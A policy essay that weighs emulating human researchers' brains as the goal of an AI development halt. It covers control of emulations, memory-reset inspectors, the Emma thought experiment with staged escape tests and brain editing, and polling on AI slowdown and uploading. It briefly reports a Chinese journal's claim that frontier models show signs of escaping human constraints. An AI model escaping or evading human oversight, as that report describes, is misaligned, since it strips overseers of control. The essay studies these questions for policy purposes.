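The sponsoring government would probably start by copying people it already trusted. If these people went on to design a superintelligence, their values could shape it and, given Forethought's point about error-free storage, might last a very long time. This is a good reason to settle who gets copied before anyone has a working emulation, while no government knows whose candidates would go first.

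The operators of the data center would have more control over an emulated person than any employer or prison has over a living one. They could slow the person down, copy them, or restart them from a moment when they were loyal. Shulman describes how a government with billions of such copies could staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with identical loyal minds, and assign one to watch each of the other residents. A government could use this power to protect a democratic constitution or to create a permanent tyranny.

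Shulman also thinks such copies might fight wars that ordinary people would not. A first strike that destroyed the enemy but also wiped out 90 percent of the attacker's population would be a catastrophe for living people. Copies that were used to deletion might see it as a temporary shortage of hardware.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest essay on Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, raises a related worry about the economy. Hanson describes a world in which fast, copied minds do nearly all the work and some biological people live on their investments. According to the essay, the copies probably wouldn't let these people keep that income, and biological humans could die out.

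These scenarios assume that running a copy takes little computing power. If each emulation needed 20,000 H100s, all the AI chips forecast for the end of 2027 could run only 5,000. No government could field an emulated army while the halt kept chips scarce. Much more efficient software could change this, as could ending the limits on chips once alignment seemed solved.

A smaller number could still start a race. If one country secretly used a tenth of those chips to run 500 copies of its best AI researchers at five times human speed, the copies would do as much research as 2,500 people. That is a lot compared with the thousands or tens of thousands who can do such work now. The other side would have good reason to suspect that this was happening in any emulation facility it could not enter, so a halt that allowed emulation would need joint control of the hardware from the start.

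Emulations might help with the inspections. Shulman suggests that rival governments each contribute copies to joint teams, which would run inside open-source software that protected them from tampering. The teams could send only short, public messages, and operators would regularly return them to a saved state. An inspector could then look at a military site, report whether it broke the treaty, and lose its memory of the visit. Governments could be much more willing to open their buildings to these inspectors than to living ones, who would remember what they saw.

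Theft is another danger. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open development would make emulation safer if the computers can be kept secure, but might make it more dangerous if they cannot. A thief who copied an emulation would in effect have kidnapped someone. To run the copy during a halt, the thief would need thousands of chips that inspectors had failed to find, so emulations would be better protected than most software.

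### Emma the Emulation

One commenter on *3. Uploading* suggested that if humanity were stuck on alignment and in great danger, researchers could edit, monitor and control a single uploaded person until the result was safe. The commenter admitted that this would mean enslaving a human-like mind. Bradley and Saad (2025) examine what such a process might involve in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*.

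In one scenario, AI causes a series of disasters in the late 2030s, including attacks on infrastructure and drone wars with mass civilian deaths. Governments ban anything more advanced than GPT-7, the leading system of 2030. By 2080 a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and monkeys. It combines brain scans from thousands of volunteers into one emulation, Emma. This is legal because the ban uses benchmarks for AI models to set its limits, and the research stays within those limits.

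Emma begins as an incoherent average of many brains, and needs millions of subjective years of trial and error before she can think clearly. The engineers then test her by tricking her into believing she has escaped and giving her what look like chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory and adjust her brain. They use fear and stress to train away unwanted thoughts, and stage a bereavement to see whether it changes her goals. They find she is most productive at office work when she believes she has just come back from vacation. Eventually OpenMind sells her to the public, with special editions for armies and dictatorships.

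Bradley and Saad list ten ways OpenMind wrongs Emma: it creates her only to use her, destroys many of her copies, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labor, confines her, stunts her abilities, and denies her any political voice. They reject the defense that her life is good overall, arguing that later pleasure does not cancel an earlier wrong, least of all one done to a copy that no longer exists. OpenMind might also say that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasoned that way, the companies would create the race they feared.

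The Emma scenario is not meant as a forecast, and some of its numbers would be impossible on the hardware estimated above. One stage of testing fits 10 million subjective years into just under two calendar years, which at five times human speed would take a million copies and 20 billion H100s. A copy of a particular adult would also start out coherent, with values of their own, and would not need millions of years of training. The scenario fits a copy of a trusted researcher less well than it fits the generic, averaged emulations that Schons expects to come first.

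Most of the ten wrongs would still be hard to avoid with a faithful copy. A good safety test has to hide that it is a test. Emma could not agree to this in advance because she did not exist, but a volunteer could agree before the scan, as people do in psychology experiments that involve deception. Bradley and Saad object that consent should be informed and ongoing, and the emulated person might change their mind. Deception would also harm the research, because someone who knows that their whole world may be staged has little reason to take the alignment problem they are given seriously.

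An emulated person could run only in a monitored facility, so they would be confined for as long as the pause lasted. Bradley and Saad compare this to imprisoning an innocent person, which is wrong however pleasant the prison is. Governments could allow visitors, a lawyer and ordinary correspondence, but a dangerous emulation could use any of these to influence people outside. The emulated people who most needed outside contact might therefore be the last to get it.

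An emulated person could be shut down without being destroyed. Binder estimates that describing an emulation's synapses takes 3 to 5 petabytes. Storing that data would cost $720,000 to $1.2 million a year at typical cloud prices, compared with $350 million a year to run the emulation. Governments could afford to keep every copy they ever paused. They would still have to say when those people would wake up, and Bradley and Saad ask what would stop the stored copies from eventually being destroyed.

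People disagree about how bad deletion would be. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly more than a third leaned toward saying the person survives, and slightly fewer toward saying they die. Someone with the first view might regard being deleted and restored from last night's copy as losing a day's memories. A program could recruit only volunteers who felt that way, but it would then leave decisions about humanity's future to people with an unusual attitude to death.

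Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to assign at least a 50 percent probability to Emma being conscious and having interests that matter morally. They argue that even a 1 percent probability would require OpenMind to justify what it did. With hundreds of emulations, the total harm would be much smaller than in their scenario, but each person would be wronged just as much.

Political rights are hard to settle for minds that can be copied. *3. Uploading* proposes one vote for each person who was originally scanned, shared among all their copies. That prevents anyone from winning an election by copying themselves, but a thousand copies who had lived apart for decades would have good reason to object to sharing one vote. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* warns that mass-produced minds could have such strong claims to resources that ignoring them would be a moral catastrophe, while honoring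 them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

Bradley and Saad's first suggestion is a global moratorium on both advanced AI and advanced emulations until there is a plan for safety and decent treatment. Anyone who accepted this would have to write the protections for emulated people before the halt could achieve its purpose.

### What would have to be true before the halt ended

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt. The two hardest to judge are a years-long record of success in alignment and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They mention a 2025 public statement with a similar test, which is broad scientific consensus and strong public support.

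A track record would be hard to build during a halt, because researchers could test their methods only on AI below the legal limit, and those methods might not work on far more capable AI. The consensus would therefore rest partly on theory, and people who distrusted today's experts would distrust it too.

A condition based on emulation could be more concrete, but "until we have emulations" would not be enough. It would have to specify at least the following:

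- how closely an emulation must match the original person, and for how many years it must stay stable
- how many people must be emulated, and which governments choose them
- how much enhancement is allowed, and who can reverse it
- what the emulated researchers must produce, and who checks it
- what happens if they conclude that nobody should build superintelligence
- what happens if emulation turns out to be impossible

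Checking a proposed solution to alignment is the hardest of these. If unenhanced people could do it reliably, there would be much less reason to enhance anyone, but otherwise they have to take the emulated researchers' word for it. Agreement within one group of copies would prove very little. The best evidence would probably be agreement between groups that were copied from different people, worked in different countries and had no contact with each other.

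If the operators erased or adjusted emulated researchers who gave unwelcome answers, the agreement of those who remained would be worthless as evidence. For selfish as well as moral reasons, governments would need to protect the researchers' right to say "not yet".

The halt would also have to outlast the arrival of emulation by a long way. Suppose slow enhancement takes 20 subjective years and alignment then takes 30, the low end of Yudkowsky's 2023 guess for unenhanced researchers:

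50 subjective years ÷ 5 = 10 calendar years

At human speed, the research would take the full 50 years. If the pause had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 82 percent chance of lasting another ten years but only a 36 percent chance of lasting another 50. These figures are illustrative, and enhanced researchers might need much less time.

Leaders may be unable to wait until any of the conditions are met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. If emulated researchers were halfway through their work by then, leaders would have better advice, but they might still have to decide before the researchers were ready.

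## Whether the public and governments would accept emulation as the goal

Leaders deciding whether to continue a halt would also have to answer to voters. Most Americans now want AI to slow down, but they may not want this so that scientists can copy people into computers. Pollsters have asked many times about the pace of AI, while the evidence on attitudes toward uploading comes mostly from psychology studies of a few hundred people each.

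### Slowing AI and stopping it

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought it was too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the overall share at 63 percent in February.

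People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, gave respondents four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. According to the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), another September poll also found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

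Support for a ban looks even weaker when voters must choose between a ban and safety standards. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll in which 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 percent to 21 percent. The same voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8 percent.

Other polls show much more support for a halt. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports strong support for a bill in Congress that would pause AI and ban superintelligence. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reports that over half of voters oppose companies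 building superintelligent AI. Many of these people would probably choose safety standards instead if given the option. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so many respondents must have supported both.

A 40-year halt is also a bigger request than a halt "until safety is proven", which poll respondents could take to mean a few months. The 30 percent support for stopping in the Quinnipiac poll is therefore a generous estimate of current support for the halt that emulation needs, though a serious accident could quickly raise support.

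The Quinnipiac poll also found that although 73 percent of people were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and only 33 percent worried more about AI acting on its own. This is awkward for the emulation plan because a halt would help with both dangers, while emulated researchers working on alignment would mainly help with AI acting on its own.

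### What signers and governments have promised

In October 2025 a mixed group of public figures called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists the conservative commentator Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice among the other signers. The signers agreed on two conditions for ending the ban, but did not have to agree on what people should do while it lasted.

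Governments have promised much less than the signers asked for.

| Position | What it contains | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until experts agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Nobody |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | A pause on AI and a ban on superintelligence | Nobody, unless it becomes law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Company safety teams and outside auditors | Six companies, voluntarily |
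| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | A warning that AI could threaten human survival | Nobody |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up the safety teams and hire the auditors by December 31. Neither step requires anyone to train a smaller model or wait longer before training the next one. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of some AI companies want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

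The accord's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). An American official who hears a proposal to ban superintelligence might now think it covers chatbots.

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). American negotiators might therefore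 find Chinese officials who already take the danger seriously. But an essay in a party journal does not amount to an offer to let inspectors into data centers. China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation and safety standards that month, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

Neither government has accepted a halt of any length, so advocates of emulation would have to persuade them to accept both a halt and emulation as its goal.

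### The scientist who wakes up in a computer

Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, has led several studies of how people judge mind uploading. Participants read a story about a scientist who lets tiny machines into his brain, where they replace his neurons one at a time and copy each of them to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rate his actions on a scale from 1 to 7, on items such as whether he acted morally and whether he should be punished.

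In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), 1,007 users of the survey site Prolific read a story. Higher scores mean more approval, and 4 is the middle of the scale.

| Belief about life after death | People | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| No afterlife | 298 | 4.58 |
| Unsure | 369 | 4.21 |
| Some form of afterlife | 340 | 3.91 |

Believers were less approving, but on average they were close to neutral. About 65 percent of the sample called themselves atheist or agnostic, far more than in the United States as a whole. Suppose a more typical group had 70 percent believers, 15 percent unsure and 15 percent nonbelievers:

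(0.70 × 3.91) + (0.15 × 4.21) + (0.15 × 4.58) ≈ 4.1

The sample's actual average was 4.2, so correcting for belief in an afterlife hardly changes the result. Other differences might matter more. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) warn in *The dark path to eternal life*, an earlier paper on the same 1,007 people, that Prolific users are probably more curious and open-minded than the public.

The 2021 paper also links approval to personality. Approval was lower among people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters (a correlation of −0.32). It was higher among people who would sacrifice one person to save several (0.26) and people high in Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for personal gain (0.18). Conservatives were somewhat more opposed than liberals. Laakasuo and colleagues think the Machiavellianism result supports the fear that selfish people would be drawn to uploading.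 Opponents of emulation could use it in a campaign, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in approval.

*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four older studies of 952 people in the United States and Finland. Approval did not clearly depend on whether the scientist in the story moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Science fiction fans approved more, and people who cared a lot about moral purity approved less. Religious people disapproved more in the American sample, but in Finland religion had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for moral attitudes. The traits they measured explained between 9 percent and about a third of the differences between people, depending on the study.

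In one of these studies, people who feared death approved more of uploading, which suggests that some saw it as a way to live longer. Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemned suicide approved more of uploading, and conclude that participants did not see it as a kind of suicide. That conclusion is shaky because, by the paper's own description, a higher score on the suicide scale meant more acceptance of suicide, which would reverse the finding. The link also disappeared when the researchers added moral attitudes to the analysis.

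Every known way to scan a brain in enough detail to emulate it destroys the brain. One of the 2018 experiments varied whether the scientist's heart kept beating, which had no effect, but his brain activity stopped in both versions. The experiment therefore can't show how much more people would accept a scan that left the person alive. The story's procedure is also much gentler than the real one, because the scientist's neurons are replaced one by one and he wakes up moments later. In a real program, the scan would kill the person, and the emulation might not run for years.

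The story also leaves out the issues that would make emulation a political question. The scientist experiments on himself without public money, and the procedure works. Only one copy of him exists, and Laakasuo and colleagues chose this version partly to keep people from thinking about two copies of one mind. Nobody plans to run him in a government data center and ask him how to build a superintelligence. Someone could rate the scientist 6 out of 7 and still vote against an emulation program that raised these issues.

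None of these samples represents a whole country, so they can't show what share of voters would accept uploading. The closest representative evidence is a Pew survey from November 2021 about a milder technology, brain chips that speed up thinking. In that survey, 56 percent of Americans thought widespread use of the chips would be bad for society, and 13 percent thought it would be good. Presumably even fewer would approve of uploading.

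### Who would leave and who would join

Bannon is the clearest example of a supporter the emulation plan could lose. His program *War Room* has had a "transhumanism editor", Joe Allen, who wrote the 2023 book *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. To people like Allen, uploading is one of the things a ban on superintelligence should prevent. Yudkowsky has argued for transhumanism since he was young, and the story in Laakasuo's later studies is adapted from one of Yudkowsky's old web pages.

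Objections to mind uploading have a long history on the American right. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, condemned it and openly appealed to disgust, as Laakasuo and colleagues note. The Catholic Church would object more specifically to killing a living volunteer to scan them, because it opposes euthanasia even for the dying. Governments could avoid some of this by scanning only people who had died of natural causes. But they would then have to choose from people dying near a laboratory, which would make it hard to select for the ability to solve alignment.

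Some supporters of a ban would also object to the plan's final aim. According to Transformer, 30 percent of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. MIRI thinks it would be a tragedy if nobody did, and the purpose of the emulated researchers would be to make it possible. Religious conservatives and secular environmentalists might agree with each other more than with Yudkowsky on this point.

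Emulation could also attract support. CBS News found Americans optimistic about what AI could do for science, and many of them may dislike a halt because it would mean giving up cures. A large program of brain research would offer some of the same benefits. Better maps of the brain could help people who study memory loss or epilepsy, long before anyone ran a human emulation. Patients' groups and neuroscientists would then have a reason to defend the halt's budget. But they might support the research without caring about uploading, which is a reason to promote the medical benefits instead of emulation.

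Supporters could also present emulation as a way to keep humans in charge. About 8 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. AI leaders clearly know how popular this is. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity should in many cases hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke up for human control. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

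Advocates of emulation could argue that humans would still be making the decisions because the emulated researchers are people, but voters would accept this only if they agreed that a copy in a data center counts as human. A July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about 64 percent of Americans expected AI to make it too hard to say what is human, and about 66 percent expected it to help humanity push beyond its current limits. At least 30 percent must have expected both, so the same voter could find emulation exciting and disturbing.

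A simple calculation shows how many people the goal would have to attract. If 60 percent of the public supports a halt and naming emulation drives away one supporter in ten, support falls by 6 points. To make up for this, advocates would have to win over 15 percent of everyone else:

6 ÷ 40 = 15%

If only 30 percent of the public supports the halt, losing one supporter in ten over the goal of emulation lowers support by 3 points, and advocates can make that up by persuading just over 4 percent of everyone else. The goal is therefore riskier for a popular halt than for an unpopular one. A small movement might gain from a vivid purpose that recruits scientists and donors.

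Indirect evidence suggests that naming emulation as the goal would lose more supporters than it gained, at least in the United States. The people it would most appeal to, science fiction fans and technologists, are a small group, and many of those who worry about AI have already heard the idea. The people most likely to leave include signers who bring in large conservative audiences. A cheap experiment could overturn this judgment. Pollsters could describe the same halt to two random groups and mention emulation to only one. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference reliably.

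### Whether to name the goal

If naming emulation reduces support, advocates will be tempted to ask for a halt without saying how it should end. That is honest if they would support a halt even without emulation and answer truthfully when asked. People often back the same policy for different reasons. Some supporters of the 1963 test ban feared radioactive fallout in milk and others wanted to slow the arms race, and neither group was deceiving the other.

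It would be dishonest to tell a church audience that a halt will keep humanity as it is while planning to use the halt to develop uploading. A reasonable test is whether supporters would feel cheated when they learned of the plan. A Catholic who campaigned for the halt to protect human dignity would have good reason to feel cheated on learning that the plan included funding laboratories to slice up volunteers' brains.

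Yudkowsky and Soares mostly pass this test. They say on their public page about enhancement that people who dislike the idea can still support the halt. But most people who hear about the halt will never read that page, and an opponent could bring it up when it would do the most damage. The row at Anthropic began with the reported views of some employees, and within days the chief executive was denying that he wanted to give up human free will. A campaign for a halt would have an even harder time, because its best-known advocate has said in public that he wants to "augment" people.

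The goal of emulation could not go unmentioned for long under a treaty, because somebody would have to approve 20,000 chips for each emulation and decide which brain research to allow. MIRI's draft treaty has an exemption process that could handle both without the treaty naming emulation. If a technical committee quietly used that process to permit the first human emulation, the decision would be legal, but it would look like a trick, and the people who already distrusted the halt would be right to say so.

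A dispute over emulation could also prevent governments from agreeing to ban superintelligence, which is a good reason to keep the subject out of the founding text. A similar dispute stopped a UN treaty on human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a ban on cloning babies, which hardly any government wanted to allow. The United States and other countries, with the Vatican's support, insisted on also banning the cloning of embryos for research, which Britain and others wanted to permit. After more than three years of argument, governments gave up on a treaty and adopted a nonbinding declaration by 84 votes to 34.

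Governments would do better to leave the goal open in the treaty and be frank about it everywhere else. They could say that emulation is one possible way to end the halt, that safer AI methods are another, and that some people want the halt to be permanent. They could fund brain mapping for its medical value and admit that it might also lead to emulation. They could also promise that nobody would scan a person for emulation until the public had voted on it.

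Waiting for a vote need not slow the work, because the insect, mouse and monkey stages take 11 to 29.5 years on the rough schedule for a crash program, and the human stage begins only after them. Voters would by then be able to judge emulation from an emulated monkey rather than from a short story about a scientist.

The public and governments might still reject emulation. Its advocates would then have to accept that result after decades of work, or try to overturn it and risk breaking up the coalition that keeps the pause in force. Some would probably prefer to settle the question at the start, when they have less to lose. But a promise made then might not hold, because many voters in year 25 of the pause would have been children, or not yet born, when it was made.
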